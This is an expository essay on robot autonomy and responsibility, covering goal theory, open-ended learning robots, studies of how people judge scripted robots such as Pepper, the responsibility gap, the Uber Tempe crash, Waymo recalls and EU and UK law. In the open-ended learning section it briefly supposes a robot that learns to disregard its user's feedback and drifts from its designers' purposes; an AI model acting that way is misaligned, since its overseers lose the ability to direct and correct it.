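They define a goal as a pair *G* = {*s*, *F*}, where *s* is the current state and *F* is a set of final states that does not yet include *s*. The system tries to get from *s* to a state in *F*. For the courtyard robot, *F* would contain the states in which it stands on the eastern square. They then compare five pairs of contrasting goals and find three of the contrasts relevant.

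| Contrast | Does it matter? | What autonomy calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in or acquired later | No | Either |
| Created inside or outside the system | No | Either |
| Single or multiple | Yes | Multiple |
| Subgoals or top-level goals | Yes | Top-level |
| Achievable once or homeostatic | Yes | Some homeostatic |

A homeostatic goal is one that the system has to keep satisfying. A son asked to wash the dishes in the sink can finish the job, but a maid told to always keep clean dishes in the cupboards has new work after every meal.

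The first two rows are relevant to the argument from design. The Unix operating system acquires a new goal whenever a user starts a process, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous. A program that generated goals at random would create them internally, but it would not be autonomous either. However, a person who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema decides autonomously, even if both options existed beforehand. Covrigaru and Lindsay conclude that every goal of a deterministic system comes either from outside or from the subgoals it constructs, so requiring truly new goals would exclude all such systems.

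Even a simple robot can meet these conditions. A robot vacuum that cleans the floor and keeps its battery charged has two top-level goals, and the battery goal is homeostatic. Its whole method of choosing between them could be one line of code that sends it to the dock when the charge falls below 20%. A programmer chose that number, and the vacuum can weigh a dirty floor against a low battery only by the rule it was given.

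Covrigaru and Lindsay partly answer this question by treating autonomy as a matter of degree and listing ten characteristics that increase it. One is robustness, which they describe as the ability to cope with situations too varied for anyone to have planned every response. Robustness is very close to non-deterministic autonomy, and the simple vacuum has little of it. Another characteristic is needing no further programming once the system starts working. Perseverance would rate lower on this because engineers keep changing its limits.

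They also say that autonomy is a property of how people describe a system, not of the system itself. If so, a robot could become less autonomous when somebody reads its code. That seems acceptable for a theory of why people call things autonomous, but it is an odd result for a theory of what robots do.

### Design affects some dimensions of autonomy more than others

Two common intuitions about control conflict. An agent seems to lack autonomy if its surroundings dictate everything it does, but it also seems like a puppet if it only carries out a plan it already contains. The planning robot fails by the first standard because its route depends on its surroundings, and the scripted robot fails by the second because it depends only on its stored plan.

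Philosophers of artificial intelligence have reconciled the intuitions by separating several dimensions of control, each a matter of degree. One is how directly the agent responds to the present situation, rather than through inner processes that reflect its past. Another is how far the agent generated its own control mechanisms. A third is how far it can examine those mechanisms and change them in light of its wider concerns.

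The reactive courtyard robot responds very directly, has only mechanisms that its designer wrote, and can't change any of them. The robot that measures its own wheel wear is slightly more autonomous in all three respects, because the penalty it assigns to gravel reflects its history and it can revise that penalty. The checkers machine generated its own weights but not the factors they apply to.

Having been designed mainly affects whether a robot generated its own mechanisms, and that can be a matter of degree. It doesn't by itself prevent a robot from drawing on its past or revising its own rules. A robot could start with a program written entirely by people and later become more autonomous.

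### Whose goals are they?

A more stubborn doubt is about the robot's goals. Roboticists usually use "autonomy" to mean that a robot performs its tasks without help, while many philosophers use it to mean that an agent chooses its own goals. By the philosophers' standard, the delivery robot seems to have no goals of its own, because the 10-point arrival bonus represents what its owner wants and a late parcel makes no difference to the robot.

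One proposal for closing the gap starts from the body. An animal has to eat to stay alive, so its hunger serves the animal itself. A robot can seek its charging dock, but it doesn't need to charge to survive. If its battery runs out, somebody can charge it a week later and it will carry on as before. Its programmer could also reverse a sign in the code so that it avoided the dock, and nothing else in the robot would counteract the change.

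This difference lies in the connection between the goal and the continued existence of whatever pursues it. Where the goal came from doesn't explain the difference, since the animal didn't choose its hunger either but got it from evolution. In their review *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo call autonomy constitutive if it depends on how a system maintains itself, and behavioural if it depends only on what the system does. They observe that researchers who use the behavioural notion tend to play down the differences between organisms and robots, while those who use the constitutive notion treat them as absolute. Much of the disagreement about robots may therefore come from the choice of notion.

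Self-maintenance also seems too narrow a test of whether a goal is an agent's own. A person on hunger strike pursues a goal that threatens her survival, and that goal may be more fully her own than her appetite is. Conversely, engineers could build a robot that would be destroyed if it ever ran out of power. It would then need to charge to survive, but it is doubtful that this would make the owner's deliveries the robot's own project.

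### Robots that form goals under a purpose

Open-ended learning makes the question practical because it leaves much of the choice of goals to the robot. *DREAM Architecture* (2020) defines it as the ability to learn a task when the designer knows neither the task nor the domain in advance, and to carry experience from one learning session to another. The robot also isn't supposed to depend on a fixed set of actions or a fixed way of describing its surroundings.

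Designers still need a way to keep such a robot useful. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) proposes that people give it a purpose, meaning something they want it to learn, do or avoid in any setting. The robot then has to work out a goal that fits where it is. If the purpose is to have one to three pieces of fruit in a container, the goal might be to put apples in a basket in one home and pears in a carrier bag in another.

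The robot's counterpart to a human purpose is a desire, which here means a set of conditions to which the robot assigns a value. Designers build in some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged or seeking new experiences. The robot learns others, called missions. A mission takes its value from the human purpose it corresponds to. If *g* maps each point *m* in the mission to a point in the purpose, and *U* gives the value the person assigns to each point in the purpose, then the robot values *m* at *U*(*g*(*m*)).

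An imaginary robot in the same work starts with two needs and an empty mission. One need is to be near a smiling person, which is worth 1. The other is to be at the charger, which is worth 1 minus the battery level, so at 30% charge it is worth 0.7. The user can fill the mission by telling the robot "well done" when it does something right. The robot multiplies each value by a priority.

Suppose the designers set the priorities at 1 for energy, 0.5 for company and 0.8 for the mission, and distance doesn't affect the robot's choices. Before the user has taught it anything, the robot chooses the charger over a smiling person when its battery is below 50%. Once it has learned a mission worth 1, it chooses the mission over the charger until the battery drops below 20%. If the designers had set the energy priority at 2, it would leave the mission for the charger whenever the battery was below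 60%.

The designers of this robot did not choose to have it put apples in a basket. The user gave it the mission and the apples were in the home, so people specified less of its behaviour before runtime than they would for a script or a fixed task. But one number set in advance changes what the robot does for much of the day, in homes the designers have never seen. The need for new experiences has an even wider effect, because it influences what the robot practises and therefore what it can do later.

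With open-ended learning, designers thus specify less detail and instead shape the standards by which the robot forms and ranks its goals. Their influence on any particular action becomes less direct, but not necessarily weaker. Learning a mission also depends on something built in, since the robot can learn from "well done" only because somebody made it treat those words as a sign of success.

The robot can create some missions itself, as steps towards other needs or missions. Suppose it finds that it can reach more fruit after clearing the table, and starts clearing tables in every room. Nobody gave it that mission, and it might go on clearing tables in a home without fruit. Samuel would still call this a subsidiary intention, but the label fits less well as the chain of missions gets longer and depends more on what the robot happened to find.

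How far the designers want that chain to extend is a separate question. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* aims to keep the robot's desires matched to human purposes and sets out the conditions under which they match. In the imaginary home, a robot that learned to disregard "well done" would have moved further from its designers' influence than one that learned to fetch pears, but by this standard it would be misaligned. Wiener saw the same conflict in slavery. Owners wanted slaves to be intelligent enough to help them and also completely subservient, and he thought they could not fully have both.

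## How do people judge a robot they know to be pre-programmed?

People hold a robot less responsible for its words if they believe a programmer chose them, but if the words are insulting, they seem to dislike the robot just as much. In *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, Horstmann and Krämer (2022) tested both reactions with a robot that praised or insulted people during a quiz. Pereboom and Mele used imaginary cases to ask whether a designed agent deserves blame, while psychologists can ask the simpler question of whether people treat advance programming as an excuse.

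People often fail to excuse one another in this way. If a cashier is curt, a customer may conclude that he is an unfriendly person without considering that he is nine hours into a shift. Psychologists call this tendency to overemphasise character and underemphasise circumstances the fundamental attribution error. In an experiment by Jones and Harris, a coin toss determined which attitude the writer of an essay had to express, but readers still took it to be the writer's real attitude.

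A script constrains behavior about as strongly as any circumstance can. Unlike a person who has to defend an assigned opinion, a robot running a script can't refuse or do it badly. Horstmann and Krämer therefore predicted that people would judge an insulting robot less harshly if they believed its insults were pre-programmed.

### A quiz with Pepper

The online experiment had 394 participants with an average age of 30, about half of them students. They first read a description of Pepper, a humanoid social robot. About half of the participants read that Pepper would create its feedback by itself and decide freely what to say. The others read that a human programmer had specified which feedback Pepper would give and when, and that the robot had no choice.

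The experimenters also varied whether Pepper gave praise or insults, and whether the description presented it as a future assistant or as a competitor that would take over human tasks. This made eight groups of 46 to 55 people.

Participants watched a short film about soil and then had 15 seconds to answer each of ten questions, such as "How big are sand grains?" The questions were deliberately hard, so that people would struggle to tell how well they were doing. After every second question, Pepper commented on their performance, saying, for example, that it was impressed by how well they were doing, or by how bad they were.

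Everyone saw recorded videos, although a loading screen suggested a live connection. The feedback was therefore scripted in all eight groups, which differed only in what people believed about where it came from. Participants then rated Pepper on scales from 1 to 5. Agency here means how much Pepper seemed to control its own actions.

| Average rating | Believed autonomous | Believed pre-programmed | Insults | Praise |
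|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.43 | 1.90 | 2.14 | 2.20 |
| Responsibility for the feedback | 1.97 | 1.48 | 1.72 | 1.74 |
| Competence | 3.07 | 2.88 | 2.80 | 3.16 |
| Sociability | 3.10 | 3.05 | 2.27 | 3.88 |
| Quality of the interaction | 2.77 | 2.82 | 2.14 | 3.46 |

Partial eta squared, the usual measure of effect size here, is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. The belief about programming accounted for 13% of the variation in agency, 9% in responsibility and 1% in competence. The difference in responsibility is about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Even so, people who believed that Pepper chose its own words rated its responsibility at only 1.97 on average, well below the middle of the scale.

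What Pepper said had a far larger effect on how much people liked it. Whether it insulted or praised them accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings of its sociability and 31% of the variation in ratings of the interaction's quality. If people excused Pepper because it was following a script, insults should have lowered these ratings less in the pre-programmed groups. Horstmann and Krämer found no sign of this (*p* = 0.60) and concluded that people had probably made the fundamental attribution error with a robot.

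### Was it an attribution error?

Participants seem to have taken the programming into account when they rated responsibility. People who thought a programmer had written the feedback held Pepper less responsible for it, which is correct when a circumstance explains the behaviour. Any error was confined to how much they liked the robot.

Even there, "error" may be too strong. The sociability scale asked people to place Pepper between pairs of words such as "cold" and "warm", which can describe how a machine behaves without implying that it has a character. A caller can call a recorded message that swears at them rude without thinking that the answering machine has a bad character. Horstmann and Krämer note that Pepper's behaviour probably affected these answers directly.

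The conclusion also rests on a null result, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. The published group sizes and standard deviations imply a margin of error of roughly 0.25 points for the excuse's effect on sociability ratings and about 0.4 points for its effect on ratings of interaction quality. Insults lowered those ratings by 1.61 and 1.32 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the excuse has no large effect, but weak evidence that people make no allowance at all.

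The nearly equal ratings of the interaction also reflect two opposite effects that almost cancel out. People who believed that Pepper was autonomous saw more agency in it, and those who saw more agency tended to rate the interaction higher. Horstmann and Krämer estimate that this path added 0.22 points. The remaining effect of believing in Pepper's autonomy was −0.27 points, so the total effect was −0.05, the difference in the table.

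The negative part came from the praised groups, where it was −0.47 points, compared with −0.04 in the insulted groups. Many participants said the praise did not match how they thought they had done. They may have expected more accuracy from a robot that supposedly judged their answers itself. The positive part is less certain, because participants rated agency and the interaction after the same quiz. Enjoying the quiz may have led them to credit Pepper with more agency, rather than the reverse.

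Insults clearly made people less willing to have Pepper as a friend only when they thought of it as a pre-programmed assistant, with an average of 1.91 compared with 2.63 for praise. Horstmann and Krämer had expected the worst ratings for a future assistant that freely chose its insults. The three-way effect behind the result accounted for only about 1% of the variation and did not appear in the other two measures of liking, so it may well be due to chance.

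In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, Edwards and Edwards (2022) had people judge human and robot speakers, a design closer to the original essay experiment. Participants attributed what both speakers said to underlying attitudes. The bias was stronger for the robot, mainly because people blamed its disposition more for unpopular behaviour. They were also more confident in their judgements of the robot's attitudes.

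Yet the same participants formed a better impression of the robot when its unpopular behaviour was coerced than when it was chosen, while coercion did not improve their impression of the human. So a robot's circumstances can improve people's impression of it, at least when they are judging a speaker. Pepper insulted the participants themselves, which may have made them less forgiving. Coercion also differs from programming because it suggests that the robot might otherwise have said something else.

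Knowing that a robot is programmed might even lead people to see more intention in what it does. Zerka (2023) studied accidents that might or might not have been deliberate, and found that people read intention into robots' accidents at least as often as into humans'. Zerka suggests that people think of a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine. On that view, a robot that knocks over a cup probably did what somebody built it to do, whereas a person may have been clumsy. People could then see intention in the robot's accident without believing that the robot had formed it, because the intention could be the programmer's.

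### Telling a program from a person

Participants in these experiments read or heard where a robot's behaviour came from. Working this out by watching the robot is harder. Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) tested whether people could tell a program from a human operator by the timing of a robot's button presses (*Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*).

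Ciardo and colleagues describe an experiment in which two participants at a time sat in separate cabins, each next to an iCub, a humanoid robot. Each person shared a task with the robot, pressing buttons in response to what appeared on a screen. Sometimes a program controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes the participant in the other cabin did.

The program varied the robot's reaction times within the human range, but how often each time occurred did not follow the human pattern. In a statement from the Italian Institute of Technology, Ciardo said the team had slightly varied the average human response profile. The robot's timing therefore varied, but people had decided beforehand how it would vary.

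Wells reports in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects* that participants guessed after 100 trials whether the program or the other person had been in control. They were right about half the time, or roughly chance, when it was the program, and more often than chance when it was the other person. Ciardo and colleagues concluded that the program had passed a nonverbal version of the Turing test.

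Participants may still have noticed a difference between the program and a human operator. They wrongly answered "human" in about 50% of the cases where the program was in control. If they correctly answered "human" in 60% of the cases with a human operator (an invented figure), something in the timing must have helped them tell the two apart. The program's timing had the right range but the wrong distribution, which could be what they noticed, though a human operator's timing may differ in other ways too.

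The experiment compared a variable program with a human operator. To show that the variation itself fooled people, it would also have needed a robot that always responded after the same delay. *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, a related experiment with the iCub, did compare variable and repetitive movement. Participants watched the robot pretend to play solitaire and occasionally turn towards a second screen. In one condition it reproduced varied head and eye movements that the researchers had recorded from a person, and in the other it repeated a single pattern.

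The varied movements were played back from a recording, so both versions followed a script and had equally little non-deterministic autonomy. An observer who took the variety as a sign that the robot was deciding for itself would have been wrong.

The way a robot is described can also affect what people do, not just what they say on a questionnaire. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a review, recounts an experiment by Stenzel and colleagues with a humanoid called Tombatossals. A participant responded to one kind of shape on a screen and the robot to another. Each shape could appear on the left or the right, but its position was irrelevant to the task. When people share such a task with a human partner, they usually respond faster if their shape appears on their own side, apparently because they also keep track of their partner's part.

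Stenzel and colleagues found this effect when they introduced the robot as intelligent and active, but not when they introduced it as a passive, deterministic machine. The effect is a small difference in reaction time, which is hard to fake, so it is less likely that people are only giving the questionnaire answers they think an experimenter expects.

### No operator or no script?

Each experiment compared the pre-programmed robot with a different alternative. In Ciardo and colleagues' work, the alternative was a robot that a person controlled remotely, so the pre-programmed robot had more operational autonomy. In the quiz, Pepper supposedly had no operator in either condition, and the alternative was a robot that made up its own feedback instead of following a script. Therefore, only the quiz tests how people react to something like non-deterministic autonomy.

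Even there, the description of the autonomous robot went further than the taxonomy does by presenting Pepper as deciding freely, while in the other description Pepper had no choice. A planner works out its own route without being free in any sense Pereboom would accept. The responsibility ratings might have differed less if participants had read only that Pepper computed its feedback from their answers, or that it had learned its remarks from recordings of teachers, which would have made it neither scripted nor free.

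Such ratings can't establish whether a robot is autonomous. In the quiz, Pepper's feedback came from the same script for everyone, yet people rated its agency half a point higher when the experimenters had falsely told them that it chose its own words. Sousa Silva and colleagues also raised perceived autonomy just by changing how a robot announced its next move.

The evidence on perception itself is also fairly limited. Horstmann and Krämer's participants were mostly young and well educated, 112 of them had never encountered a robot, and they spent about nine minutes with videos of Pepper. People might react differently to a robot that insulted them at home every day. *I Blame You Anyways!*, a conference abstract by Horstmann and Krämer, describes the same design with the same number of participants, so it appears to concern the same experiment and doesn't count as a replication. Ciardo and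 colleagues used a physically present robot but asked a different question.

Blame is even harder to judge from these results, because people didn't rate the robot and its programmers separately. They answered four questions about which of the two was responsible, and the answers formed a single scale. Someone who held both fully responsible could have received the same score as someone who held neither responsible. The scale also didn't measure the responsibility of the user, who in this case was the person being insulted.

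An earlier experiment by Kim and Hinds (a different Kim from the one who led the taxonomy), which Horstmann and Krämer summarise, also considered how much users blamed themselves. People blamed a highly autonomous robot more, relative to themselves and other participants, than a less autonomous one. Greater autonomy shifted blame for errors to the robot, but not credit for successes. By contrast, people held Pepper almost equally responsible for insults and praise. The two results are compatible because blaming a robot for a shared failure protects a person's own reputation, while someone who has just been insulted gains nothing by blaming Pepper rather than its programmers, or the reverse.

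A better test would show everyone the same accident, such as a household robot dropping a glass. Some participants would read that programmers had scripted the movement, others that the robot had planned it on the spot, and others that it had learned it from the owner's demonstrations. Everyone would rate the blame due to the robot, the manufacturer and the owner on separate scales. A single scale like Pepper's could not detect blame moving from the manufacturer to the owner, a shift that seems most likely when the robot has learned from the owner's demonstrations.

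## Who answers for what a robot does on its own?

When a robot injures somebody, the people who might have to answer for it include its designers, operator, owner and seller. Courts and philosophers usually choose among them by asking who controlled the machine and who could have foreseen the harm. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harms learning machines cause, because nobody had enough control over the machine.

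### How makers lose control

Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. A machine's manual lets an operator meet this condition by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that of a candle. Occasionally nobody is at fault, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Society then bears the cost.

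Now suppose the vehicle learns. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it still falls into a hole, the operator can point out that she gave no command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars.

Matthias describes a gradual change in the programmer's role from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". A programmer who writes every statement can inspect every statement, so she is responsible for its errors. She can only use tests to infer what a neural network has learned. If the network keeps learning while in use, those tests go out of date, and she has to allow mistakes because the machine learns by trial and error.

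Matthias's example is a group of elevators that learns the traffic in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to keep idle elevators there, then stop when the conference ends. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on that floor for half an hour and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach a minimum. Matthias thinks such a proof doesn't settle who is responsible for this particular wait, since nobody could have predicted it.

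This step seems too quick. The manufacturer could foresee that somebody would be stranded, even if it could not foresee which executive, and it could have added a fixed rule that no call waits longer than five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point, though it may matter more to the person left waiting.

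Another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, has the same difficulty. Its designers made it err on the side of false alarms because missing a cancer would be worse. They can't know which healthy patients will get a false alarm, but they chose to have more false alarms, and a patient can reasonably ask them to defend that choice.

The argument is also weaker for a policy that stops learning before release, because its designers can test the exact policy that customers will use, although they can't test it in every situation.

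### Does the gap exist?

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven replied in 2018 with an account of "meaningful human control" that sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and appreciate their own responsibility for it.

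Neither condition requires an operator at runtime. The delivery robot that hits a trolley to save seven steps fails the tracking condition, because its choice of route doesn't respond to its owner's reasons for avoiding collisions. Giving a person a joystick wouldn't necessarily solve this if she had only half a second to react. On this account, companies can prevent responsibility gaps by building robots that respond to the right reasons and by giving the right people the knowledge they need. The account is less helpful when people's reasons conflict, such as when a manager wants faster deliveries and the staff want more space.

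Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices that includes asking people for reasons, imposing sanctions and judging character. Even if nobody deserves blame for stranding the executive, the building's owner can still demand an explanation from the manufacturer and insist on a change. Tigard even allows that people can direct some of these responses at the machine.

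That is a good reply to the claim that nothing remains to be done after such an accident, but it doesn't fully answer Matthias, who worries about blaming people unfairly. An injured person may get an explanation, a payment and a corrected robot without learning that anyone wronged them. Whether this leaves a gap depends largely on whether responsibility has to include blame.

### The crash in Tempe

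On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving software to a Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

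| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
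| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software kept losing track of her movement. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object. Whenever it reclassified an object, it ignored the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to travel along it. It could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk only if it continually classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

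When the software placed her in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's emergency rules applied. They covered any situation that called for a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator. After that second, it would brake to the permitted maximum only if this could prevent the collision. Maximum braking couldn't prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 miles per hour.

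A rough calculation from the logged speeds shows how much the lost history mattered. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. At 1.2 seconds it had about 22 metres left, and would have needed 27 metres to stop even if it had immediately decelerated at 7 metres per second squared. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

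Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no mechanism for resolving conflicting brake commands. In a simulation by Volvo, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result.

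The operator was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last glance there began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked only afterwards.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB also cited as factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient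 oversight of automated vehicle testing.

These findings don't assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. In 2019, a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020, Arizona prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

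The crash is a poor example of the gap Matthias described. The part of the software that classified objects was probably trained, and nobody could have listed all its mistakes in advance. But Uber chose the rules that made those mistakes so dangerous, including the one-second delay. The company evidently had control over two of those rules, because it changed them after the crash. It made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and let it brake as hard as permitted to soften a collision it couldn't prevent.

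Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions fit the case better. People often cross roads outside crosswalks, and the car did not respond properly to that fact. Tracing leads to the operator, who had three weeks of training and neglected the job she had accepted. It also leads to the people who made her the main safeguard and then had the software withhold an alert for a second in an emergency. Only the operator was convicted, although she had no say in how the software braked.

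### Waymo and the school buses

A driverless taxi has no driver to blame. In December 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights or extended stop arms. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the behaviour to two parts of the software that interacted badly.

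An existing feature kept Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 added a new method for predicting what other road users were about to do. With the new method, a car that had stopped for a school bus could be wrongly classified as blocking it, and the older feature then made the car drive on.

People at Tesla wrote a rule for rolling through stop signs, but Waymo's cars passed school buses without anyone having to write a rule for it. All of this behaviour still counts as specified before runtime. The first known Waymo incident was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

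A recall requires a manufacturer to correct a safety defect, even if nobody foresaw it. Recalls work well when a fleet runs the same software, because the same correction works for every car. If each car had kept learning from its own trips, Waymo might have had to look for a slightly different fault in each one.

The update may not have been enough. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

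At least one later incident also involved a human error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The assistant's answer was wrong, but Waymo's designers had decided how much the car would rely on it. The number of incidents after the update therefore can't show by itself whether the corrected software failed.

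Waymo has since recalled its software for other reasons. Its cars sometimes drove at speed in freeway construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On faster roads, the cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy for this, which was to keep the cars away from places and weather where a flooded road was likely. By restricting where a robot works, a company can take responsibility for behaviour it doesn't yet know how to correct.

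### Where the law draws the line

European law treats software that learns differently from software that follows written rules, but each law draws the line according to its purpose. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. One of its recitals excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using only rules defined by people. The Act therefore covers a robot with a learned policy, whether or not the policy keeps adapting after release, but not a scripted robot.

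It is harder to tell whether a planner meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula. The courtyard planner works in much the same way. But the guidelines also list search and optimisation methods among the techniques that can make a system AI, if it reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded. A planner can fall outside the Act even if it leaves a robot's whole route open, while the Act probably covers a small trained model that recognises one kind of box.

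The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and workforce management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as toys, medical devices and lifts, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A learned safety component in a lift could come under the later date. The software that left Matthias's executive waiting probably wouldn't, because a long wait isn't a safety failure.

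For most industrial robots, the more important change is that AI built into products under the EU's Machinery Regulation is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains. The stated reason was to simplify the rules by regulating AI in machinery through machinery law, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

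The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applying from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" before the machine goes on sale. Such a machine must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It is less clear whether the phrase includes a policy that finished learning in the factory. "Self-evolving" suggests that the machine must still be changing, but a trained policy did evolve from data, and a regulator could reasonably want somebody to check it.

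The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court deciding whether a product was defective has to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. One recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought it unjust to hold makers liable for what they couldn't predict. The directive comes close to answering him directly, because it makes them pay compensation without implying that they deserve blame.

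British regulations under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 define robot autonomy to help determine which company takeovers buyers must report to the government. Under the September 2024 version of the schedule *Advanced robotics*, a robot is autonomous if it can act independently of human control, even if it also uses manual control or pre-programmed operations. Autonomy "may include" choosing actions that vary with the environment, or learning from experience.

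The British definition lists pre-programmed operations beside remote control, as something added to independent action. This suggests that its drafters saw programming as another kind of human control. If so, a script alone would not be enough to meet the definition. Read literally, though, the definition could cover a scripted arm with no operator, because it makes variable behaviour optional. The definition doesn't determine who pays for an injury, which in Britain depends mainly on negligence law and the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

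### Two robots in a warehouse

Suppose a manufacturer sells two robots to a warehouse in the EU in March 2027, and each injures a worker. The scripted robot drives a fixed route at 1.5 metres per second and brakes when its scanner detects something a metre ahead. The trained robot chooses its own route and brakes for people according to a policy learned from recordings.

| Rule | Scripted robot | Trained robot, fixed after sale | Trained robot that keeps learning |
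|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Outside | An AI system, but outside the direct high-risk rules for products | The same |
| Independent assessment of learned safety functions | Not required | Unclear | Required |
| Product liability | Manufacturer pays if the robot is defective | The same | The same, and the court considers its ability to learn |
| British definition of autonomy | Arguable | Met | Met |

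An expert could show the scripted robot's defect from two numbers in its specification, its speed and its braking rate. If it travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.5²/2 = 1.125 metres to stop, so it will hit anyone who steps out a metre in front of it and stands still.

The trained robot always braked for people in the manufacturer's tests, but it hits a worker who is carrying a large sheet of cardboard. Perhaps none of the training recordings showed a person half hidden like this, but nobody can point to a faulty line of code. The directive helps the worker by letting the court presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In countries that allow this defence, the manufacturer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that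 would be hard to maintain when the defect concerns warehouse workers carrying cardboard.

A robot that keeps learning might discover after two months that turning corners more tightly saves time, and then hit somebody while doing it. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls.

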